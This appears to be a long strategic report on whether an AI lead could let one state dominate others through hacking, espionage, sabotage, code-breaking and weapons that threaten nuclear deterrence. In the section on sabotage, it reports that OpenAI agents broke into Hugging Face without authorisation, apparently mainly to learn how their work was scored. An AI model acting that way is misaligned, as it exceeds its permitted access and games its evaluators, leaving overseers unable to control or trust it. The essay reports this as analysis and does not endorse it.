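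Anthropic's 2026 report goes further, claiming that AI has collapsed the gap in labor and tools between state agencies and individual hackers. According to CyberScoop, its cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for developing ways to exploit flaws. But a large agency has advantages that a model cannot supply, such as human agents, access to undersea cables and legal power over technology companies on its territory. These advantages matter most against the hardest targets. Oesch and colleagues themselves expect two tiers, with a few states using the most advanced models and many others using adequate ones.

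Small states can still gain a lot by attacking weaker targets. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, a very large sum for such a poor country. Rich countries also have more computers to defend and depend on them more. If adequate AI becomes cheap everywhere, the leading country could have the best hackers and still lose more from hacking than it gains. Meserole expects hackers to attack poorly protected infrastructure more often, because automation makes it worth attacking targets that once weren't worth a skilled hacker's time.

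### What better espionage would be worth

AI can help intelligence agencies analyse data as well as steal it. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI. An agency that could read everything it collected would find connections that its staff now miss. It would also have the capacity to spy on minor ministries, suppliers and local officials that it now ignores.

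Knowing more does not always let a state change what happens. American and British agencies learned much of Russia's plan to invade Ukraine before February 2022. Their governments used the information to warn the world, prepare sanctions and speed up weapons deliveries, but Russia still invaded. Secrets are worth more when a government can act on them by itself, for example by copying a stolen design or holding out for the price it knows the other side will pay.

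The target can also feed false information to the spies. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015) that hackers depend on deception, but defenders can use it too. A defender can plant fake documents or build a decoy network, so an attacker who steals a file may not know whether to believe it. AI could produce convincing decoys cheaply. Oesch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers recognized that an attacker was an AI agent and made it fail by changing how the system responded to it.

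Even so, espionage is the use of hacking that AI has most clearly improved, and a short lead in it could have lasting effects. An agency that is ahead for six months can copy documents that remain useful for years and set up access that outlasts its lead. The shift between the United States and China would probably be marginal, because both have capable agencies and each would lose more secrets to the other. It could be large for a small country that lacks the staff or models to keep intruders out and negotiates with a state able to read most of its government's files.

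### Sabotage and the trilemma

Political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) why sabotage by hacking often disappoints the states that attempt it. Hackers have to work in secret through systems that others designed and run. They want speed, intensity (a large effect) and control over the outcome, but improving one of these tends to worsen the others. A fast operation leaves little time to study the target, so the effect is likely to be small or unpredictable. A large effect that the attacker can control takes long preparation, during which the defender may discover the operation.

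Stuxnet achieved intensity and control but was slow to develop. The malicious program, which journalists and researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Its makers spent years on it and needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Control was also imperfect. The program spread to about 100,000 computers worldwide, though it did little harm to most of them. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other Iranian nuclear sites.

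Russian military intelligence gave timing a higher priority when it attacked the satellite company Viasat. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of the company's modems. The Ukrainian army used the network, but a senior Ukrainian official later said it was mainly a backup. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Viasat replaced modems, and Ukraine soon received other satellite terminals. Because the attack supported an invasion, it also falls on the military side of the distinction between an agency's hacking and fielded military AI.

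In 2017, Russia almost completely lost control of NotPetya, a destructive program that its hackers spread through Ukrainian accounting software. It did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by an American government estimate, and hit Russian companies too.

AI most clearly loosens the limit on speed, because it can explore many networks at once and write in hours what used to take a team weeks. It may also increase intensity, because a model can read the manuals for unfamiliar industrial equipment and suggest what would break it. The newer Mythos version's success on Cooling Tower is early evidence of this, although that simulation had no active defenders. If AI makes reconnaissance ten times faster, a state can act faster without giving up control, which makes the trilemma less severe.

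Control will probably improve least. An attacker usually cannot rehearse on the real target, and a model that makes up passwords could also misjudge what will happen when it shuts down a pump. The AI itself may also be hard to control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their work. A state that sent hundreds of agents into a rival's power grid would also risk them doing something it had not intended, with worse consequences.

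AI also does not remove the physical obstacles to sabotage. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so someone had to bring the program inside. Operators can also recover from an attack by switching equipment to manual control, restoring backups and installing spare parts. AI will probably let more states carry out sabotage faster, especially against small utilities with poor defenses. In peacetime, the effect on the balance of power would probably be small, because most victims recover within days or weeks. The same attack could matter much more during a war, when an enemy is ready to exploit even a short outage.

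### The "splendid first cyber strike"

A much larger shift would require an attack that left the victim unable to retaliate. Mitre's testimony to the Senate gives, as an example of a wonder weapon, an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it makes possible "a splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys all the weapons an enemy could use to retaliate. Mitre's version would stop only retaliation by hacking, so the victim would still have its aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons unless the attack disabled those too.

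A first strike of this kind is much harder than espionage because it has to work everywhere at once. Suppose a state attacks 100 networks, with the same independent chance of success against each. The table shows the state's chance of getting into at least one network, which may be enough for a spy, and its chance of disabling all 100.

| Chance of success against each network | At least one of 100 | All 100 |
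|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Practically zero |
| 90% | Practically 100% | 0.003% |
| 99% | Practically 100% | 37% |
| 99.9% | Practically 100% | 90% |

A spy who fails can also try again later, whereas the first failure in a surprise attack may warn the victim. In reality, the results would not be independent. If all the networks ran the same flawed software, discovering one flaw might give an attacker access to all of them, so total success would be more likely than the table shows. Governments can reduce this risk by using different systems and keeping some of them offline.

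Retaliation by hacking also requires very little equipment. A few dozen people with laptops could work from rented servers in other countries, or use access they had gained to the attacker's networks years before. To prevent this, the attacker would have to find the intruders in its own power grids, banks and telephone companies and remove them. Defensive programs such as Glasswing might therefore weaken a rival's cyber retaliation more than attacking the rival would.

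An attack on nuclear command systems would be more serious, but it would be hard to use as a threat. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a state which has secretly disabled a rival's missiles cannot reveal this without prompting the rival to repair them. If the attacker keeps quiet, the rival will believe its missiles work and have no reason to back down. The attacker also can't fully test the attack, so it would risk nuclear war on software that might fail.

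No public test has shown AI hacking to be nearly reliable enough for a first strike that would leave a rival unable to retaliate. The newer version of Mythos took over an undefended network in 60% of its attempts. Models have improved since then, but so have defensive tools, and a victim could restore some of its systems within days. Domination through hacking would require near-perfect success, a rival with no comparable AI, and some way of dealing with that rival's nuclear weapons.

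### Why hacking is a weak way to coerce

Coercion means making another government change its policy through threats or limited harm. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke argued that hacking alone seldom coerces a government, because the damage is usually temporary. An army can use a blackout to seize territory, but if no army follows, the victim can wait for power to return.

Threats are also hard to make believable. If a government says only that it can shut down some of a rival's infrastructure, the rival may think it is bluffing. If it names the power company and proves that it is inside, the company can remove the hackers. The target would have to believe that giving in would end the danger, but a hacker can't easily prove that it has left a network, whereas an invader can withdraw its troops in full view.

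Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, comes closest to a standing threat of this kind. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations in the United States, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. The United States warned the companies and began removing the intruders, but did not publicly change its policy toward Taiwan.

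Even much weaker states have resisted. In July 2022, hackers working for Iran attacked the Albanian government's computers and took many public services offline. The hackers criticized Albania for sheltering an Iranian opposition group. Albania continued to shelter the group and broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

AI could make one of these problems smaller. A state that finds new security flaws every week can reveal one as a demonstration, since it will soon have others. It could also attack again each time the victim repaired its systems, making temporary damage continuous. A lead would matter more here than AI in general, because a victim with an equally good model could find and fix the same flaws. A small country that relied on a few banks and one telephone network, and had no access to such a model, might then give in to the attacker's demands.

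AI hacking would probably add little pressure on a state with its own frontier models and strong armed forces. Such a state could repair its systems, retaliate in kind or respond with force, and the attacker would have to consider all three before making a threat. The attacker would also have no convincing way to promise to leave the networks once its target had complied.

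## Could an AI lead let one state break other states' codes?

A state that broke the mathematics behind modern encryption could read other states' messages without entering their networks, so those states would have no intrusion to detect. In December 2026, American officials confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. No public evidence shows that any state can yet use these weaknesses to read messages. The effect on the balance of power would depend on how long one country could keep such a discovery to itself and how quickly others could change their codes.

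### What public-key encryption protects

Two people who share a secret key can scramble their messages with a fast cipher such as AES. A browser and a bank's website have no shared key when they first connect, but public-key encryption lets them agree on one even if someone is listening. It also makes possible digital signatures, which prove that a software update or a payment order came from the right sender.

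RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, works because two prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Take the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key is 33 and an exponent, here 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The private key is 7 because multiplying it by the exponent gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore work out the private key. Real keys use products of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split them.

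Nobody has proved that no quick method exists, either. People trust RSA because decades of attempts to break it have failed. The same is true of elliptic-curve systems, which rely on a different problem. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. No such computer exists yet, but in 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements, known as post-quantum standards. The main ones are ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. These problems seem very hard to solve without the key, but nobody has proved that they are.

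### Why a mathematical break differs from a software flaw

A mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm can affect every product that uses the algorithm, whoever wrote the software. The makers then have to replace the algorithm, and sometimes the hardware that contains it. A flaw in a single program, by contrast, exposes only the computers that run that program, and an update can fix it.

Breaking a code also exposes old messages. If an agency recorded a ministry's encrypted traffic in 2020 and learned to decrypt it in 2027, nothing the ministry did in 2027 would protect those messages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Forged signatures are less useful to a spy because they cannot be used retroactively, and a forged software update may leave evidence, while decrypting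 a recording leaves none on the victim's computers.

The agency still has to obtain the traffic, for example by tapping undersea cables. Governments can also protect their most important links with secret keys that couriers deliver by hand, so a break in public-key encryption would not expose everything.

### What secret codebreaking has changed before

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from breaking high-level enemy ciphers in the Second World War, above all the German Enigma. It helped the Allies steer convoys away from German submarines. In February 1942, the submarines in the Atlantic switched to a more complicated Enigma, and British codebreakers could not read their messages for about ten months. German investigators considered several times whether the Allies had broken Enigma, and each time decided it was safe.

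F. H. Hinsley, who worked at Britain's codebreaking center and later wrote the official history, estimated that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. He acknowledged that nobody could know what the Soviet army or the atomic bomb would have done in the extra time. John Keegan was more skeptical in *Intelligence in War* (2003). He pointed to Crete, where the British commander knew the German plan of attack from Ultra but still lost the island in May 1941.

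Ultra was useful mainly to armed forces that could act on a message within hours. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is a better example of codebreaking in peacetime. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that the agencies could read messages sent on them. Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries over the years. During the Camp David peace talks of 1978, the NSA could read messages between Egypt's president and Cairo. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 but soon went back to buying its machines.

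An internal CIA history called the operation the intelligence coup of the century, and *Operation Rubicon* (2020), by the historian Richard Aldrich and colleagues, also presents it as a success. Its effect on events is harder to show. Reading Iranian messages did not free the Americans Iran held hostage for 444 days from 1979. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation gave the United States more insight into weaker states than into its main rivals.

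### The published results of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models found new weaknesses in several cryptographic algorithms, including post-quantum candidates and simplified versions of AES. Full AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns*, an AI-generated summary, says the findings compromised no system in use.

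On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. One describes a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems on module lattices, the type behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in "quasi-polynomial" time. This means the work it needs grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than the exponential work of earlier attacks. That alone does not make it faster at the sizes people use, as this invented example shows.

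| Problem size (n) | Steps for an exponential attack, 2ⁿ | Steps for a quasi-polynomial attack, 2 to the power (log₂ n)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵¹² |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |

The real standards are in the situation described in the first row. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack on them would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It advises organizations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to design systems in which a broken scheme can be replaced quickly.

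The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic also found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Still, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), the company said its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family that includes module lattices. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found the results somewhat reassuring because AI companies were evidently looking for attacks on the new standards, and this was the best they had found.

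These papers give no state an advantage in espionage today. The attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has, and every government can read about it.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days later, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, and also saw no immediate threat. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic had reported.

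None of the agencies named the weakened algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know have promised to keep quiet, so outsiders have to rely on hints.

The main hint is the NSA's guidance to find and remove certain algorithms. Valsorda inferred from it that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) urged more caution, because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type and may leave out others that are secure. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that the NSA does not currently approve the listed algorithms for national security systems and does not call them broken or weakened in its guidance. The guidance allows larger versions of older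 algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

In the fullest account so far, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

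The next day, Axios reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which no computer could complete. If, for example, a new method needed only 2⁸⁰ steps, it would cut the work by a factor of about 280 trillion. Breaking a key would still take a great deal of compute, but a large data center might manage it.

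The existence of the weaknesses is well supported, since both companies and officials in two countries have confirmed it. Their severity remains unknown.

### Did the companies stop looking?

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). But the companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

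VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied with the request. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One of the two said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The lattice papers Anthropic published in late November do not disprove the pause, because it could have finished most of the work earlier.

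According to the same report, the NSA was considering rules that would require government security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. In the 1990s, the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, but eventually failed.

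### How long could one country keep a break?

A company would probably be the first to know of such a discovery. The US government learned of the 2026 weaknesses because the companies reported them, and VandeHei says the first private conversations took place in the summer. American officials therefore knew about some of this work for months before they warned the public.

Mathematical discoveries about codes used to stay secret for years. Clifford Cocks, at the British agency GCHQ, devised the system now called RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors did. IBM and the NSA knew in 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. Academics rediscovered it only around 1990.

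AI will probably shorten such leads. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. A Chinese company whose models are only months behind might soon do the same. A rival could also steal a mathematical method, which may fit on a few pages. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear this.

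A break would stay exclusive longer if it took a lot of compute. Suppose breaking one key occupied a large data center for a day. A country that could spare ten such centers would break 3,650 keys a year, enough to target selected officials. It could not read everyone's messages, because modern connections usually create a new key for each session. A method that needed little compute would expose far more messages, but anyone who learned it could use it.

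### How quickly can the targets change their codes?

In late 2025, the internet company Cloudflare reported that most of the human web traffic reaching its network already used post-quantum key exchange. Older government systems and industrial equipment take longer to convert. According to Matishak and Martin, a June 2026 order from President Trump requires the most important US systems to adopt post-quantum methods for setting up keys by 2030 and for making digital signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

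The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether a migration is fast enough. If data must stay secret for x years and the migration takes y years, an attack that arrives in less than x + y years will expose some of the data. A ministry that needs ten years of secrecy and takes four years to migrate is safe only if no attack arrives for 14 years. If one arrives after two years, the attacker can read new messages for the two years until the migration ends, as well as anything it recorded earlier.

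China's official public-key standard, SM2, also uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda's inference is right and the weakness applies to all curves of that size, many Chinese government messages could be at risk. But the NSA's warning was public, so Chinese officials can switch to stronger encryption too.

### The cost of keeping a weakness secret

As with software flaws, a government that keeps a weakness secret leaves its own country's banks, companies and software updates exposed. The NSA has sometimes reasoned that "nobody but us" could exploit a particular weakness, but that can be wrong. Many cryptographers suspect that the agency built a back door into Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers. The American company Juniper used Dual EC in its network equipment, and around 2012 intruders changed one of the numbers in Juniper's version, apparently so that they could decrypt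 traffic themselves.

A government could upgrade its own systems first and say it was protecting them from quantum computers. That would work best for classified networks. The government could not quietly upgrade every bank and hospital, because the technology companies that serve them also sell to foreign customers.

### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, according to a summary by Anthropic and OpenAI. She favors disclosing findings carefully so that defenders can benefit from them before attackers do.

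The companies that cite this argument have an interest in continuing their research, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the delay is about two thirds as long as the lead. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do whatever research Americans could not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work.

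Goldwasser's case is stronger than the case for a pause, provided that the companies can protect what they find. A pause has a clear advantage, since nobody can steal a method that does not yet exist. That would be a good reason to wait if rivals could not find the method themselves and defenders were nearly ready. But American agencies have years of migration ahead, and a pause helps only until a rival makes the discovery.

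### Will secrets last as long?

Pruet and colleagues ask more broadly whether AI will shorten the life of secrets. Better encryption would solve only part of the problem, because a model might also infer a secret from public statements, purchases and travel. If half of a government's remaining secrets came out every 25 years, half would survive a 25-year classification period, but only about 3% would survive if half came out every five years. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a state might have to plan for its rivals to learn its intentions sooner.

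In peacetime, a secret code break would probably shift the balance between the United States and China only slightly. Both can protect their most important links in other ways, and either would have several months at most before the other might find the same weakness. A break could matter much more in a war, when reading the enemy's orders for even a few weeks might decide a battle. The shift could also be large for a small country that takes ten years to replace its encryption, because a stronger state could read its diplomatic messages the whole time. But even a complete break would not let the leader dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

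## Could AI-accelerated research produce weapons that undo nuclear deterrence?

Growth, hacking and code-breaking all give a state limited power over a rival with nuclear weapons. A state with a second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rivals can bargain with such a state, sanction it and spy on it, but they risk nuclear retaliation if they threaten its territory or its government's survival. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that contests between nuclear states depend less on wealth or weapons than on which side will risk more. They gave the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, but they have had little success in changing its policy on the issues it cares about most.

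Weapons research could matter more than the other routes because it might remove the limit that nuclear deterrence places on them. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats the survival of deterrence as what decides how much the winner of an AGI race would gain.

This route ends in the armed forces, which would have to operate whatever the laboratories produced. But the weapon need not contain any AI.

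### The case for a decisive weapon

The boldest claim comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

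Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive, even against a nuclear power. In his scenario, better sensors would find that country's submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage its weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

The Gulf War supports only part of this. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could win without destroying everything. The coalition's crews had also trained with their equipment for years, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the result depended on Iraqi mistakes as well as technology. Most importantly, the coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, as Keir Lieber and Daryl Press recall in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). Of the coalition's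 tasks, this one most resembles a nuclear first strike.

Pruet and colleagues give a more specific example, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, each designed to serve for about 40 years. Before the last one first deploys, the science would be 50 years beyond what the Navy could have expected when that submarine retires.

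The example is only an illustration. It describes what researchers would know, and someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the ocean. No one knows whether a century of research would overcome the physics that makes submarines hard to detect.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly search by sound. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and adds noise. According to Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide because neither has heard the other.

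American missile submarines also have tens of millions of square kilometers to hide in. Suppose a navy wants to watch 30 million square kilometers with sensors that each detect submarines up to 10 kilometers away. Each sensor covers about 314 square kilometers, so the navy needs roughly 95,000 of them. If AI doubles the range by picking out fainter sounds, each sensor covers four times the area, and 24,000 are enough. The navy would still have to maintain the network in waters where its rival could cut cables, jam signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

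Magnetic sensors could avoid some of the problems of sound, because a submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, make very sensitive magnetic detectors but need extreme cold. Pruet and colleagues note that researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and would be more practical at sea, but had seen no confirmed breakthrough by February 2026. Even with a breakthrough, the magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector 1,000 times as sensitive can find the same hull only ten times as far away, provided natural magnetic variation does not drown out the signal.

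Experts disagree about how much these advances together could expose submarines. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that by the 2030s sensors may reveal what is under the sea much as radar revealed what was in the air. It predicts that ships, drones, satellites and seabed cables will share data that AI can combine. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks satellites could use radar to spot the wakes of moving submarines and lasers to detect some submarines down to 200 meters. Underwater drones would then follow them.

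In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined emerging technologies for detecting missile submarines and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar data would improve detection. The improvement would be gradual, and he considers a threat to the submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. An earlier summary of the research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains that quantum sensors do not address what currently limits detection, while satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible.

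Sanchez has the better evidence because he estimated what each technology would have to achieve, while the more alarming accounts mostly show that a sensor can work in favorable conditions. His conclusion is less secure if AI greatly speeds up research, because an advance that looks implausible for the next few decades might then arrive sooner.

The danger is also greater for Russia and China than for the United States. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. Stefanick explains that Russian and Chinese submarines are still easier to detect than American ones and leave from ports near US allies. Both countries therefore keep them close to home, where ships, aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can protect them. A breakthrough in detection would help the United States more than it would help China, but better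 sensors would also help China find American submarines sent to hunt its own.

### Finding launchers and hitting silos

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels or forests. An attacker that photographs a launcher learns where it was but has to guess how far it has driven since. The table is based on an assumed speed of 40 kilometers an hour in any direction.

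| Time since the last image | Distance the launcher could have driven | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 160 km | 80,000 km² |
| 48 minutes | 32 km | 3,200 km² |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² |

Commercial satellites have already moved some way down this table. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that Planet's 21 SkySat satellites could photograph a given place every four hours on average, and that Planet intended to cut this to as little as 48 minutes. By simple proportion, an image every five minutes would take about 1,000 such satellites. At under $5 million each, they would cost less than $5 billion to build. Launch prices have fallen from about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

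The satellites are therefore affordable without AI. AI would be useful for reading the images, since the United States already collects more than its analysts can examine. It could also reduce the area an attacker would have to bombard, and so the number of warheads needed.

But cameras can't see through clouds, and although radar can, it can't see inside tunnels. The hiding side can use cheap methods such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys, and moving when no satellite is overhead. In a crisis, it could attack the satellites. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argues that scholars have greatly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they assume that crews will not hide their launchers well. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) concluded that fairly simple countermeasures could defeat the space radar that the United States was then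 proposing, but that the American arsenal was so large that the missiles' survival was still not guaranteed.

Better navigation and guidance have already made missiles in fixed underground silos much more vulnerable. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If an attacker fires one such warhead at each of 200 silos, about 20 should survive. If it fires two at each and their failures are independent, about two should survive.

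This happened without frontier AI and did not end deterrence. States with silos can launch their missiles before incoming warheads arrive, and Russia and China also have submarines and mobile launchers. Lieber and Press conclude that the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their arsenals, but weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

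An attacker with good missile defenses would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground. Golden Dome, the system that President Trump ordered in 2025, is meant to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before they release their warheads and decoys. But satellites keep moving, so most of the interceptors are too far away to reach a missile when it takes off.

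FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) uses a 1990 model by Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller to estimate how many interceptors such a system needs. The estimate depends mainly on the absentee ratio, the number of interceptors in orbit for each one close enough to act. In a simplified version, an interceptor that can reach any missile within 600 kilometers in the time available covers about 1/450 of the Earth's surface, so about 450 must be in orbit to keep one in range.

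The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system like the one Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains that the plan includes 7,800 interceptor satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched almost together. Each satellite would cost $22 million, and nearly 1,600 would need replacing each year, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Buying them all would cost $723 billion.

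The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. That figure and CBO's estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years may describe different systems. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has said that the interceptors will not go into production if they are unaffordable (Defense One, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes CBO's warning that even the more expensive system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

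Pimpale argues that AI could reverse these economics. He compares the cost of building one more missile with the cost of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender loses. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the defender wins. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

CBO's figures suggest that even a tenfold saving would not make interceptors in orbit cheaper than the missiles they are meant to stop. The figures imply a cost of about $72 billion for each missile in a simultaneous launch, which a tenfold saving would cut to $7.2 billion. If AI also helped engineers double each interceptor's reach, each one would cover four times the area, and the cost would fall to about $1.8 billion. A rival could still build nine more missiles for that price, even if each cost $200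 million.

A first strike would make missile defense easier by destroying most of the missiles before launch, but one surviving Russian or Chinese submarine could still launch more than the ten missiles in CBO's plan. A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles and a Chinese Type 094 carries 12. A state could also avoid missile defenses altogether. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean.

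### Why partial success may not be enough

An attacker would have to solve these problems on the same day. Suppose a rival has five submarines at sea and 20 launchers on the road, and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each submarine and a 95% chance of destroying each launcher. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all 25 is about 21% (0.9⁵ × 0.95²⁰). The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

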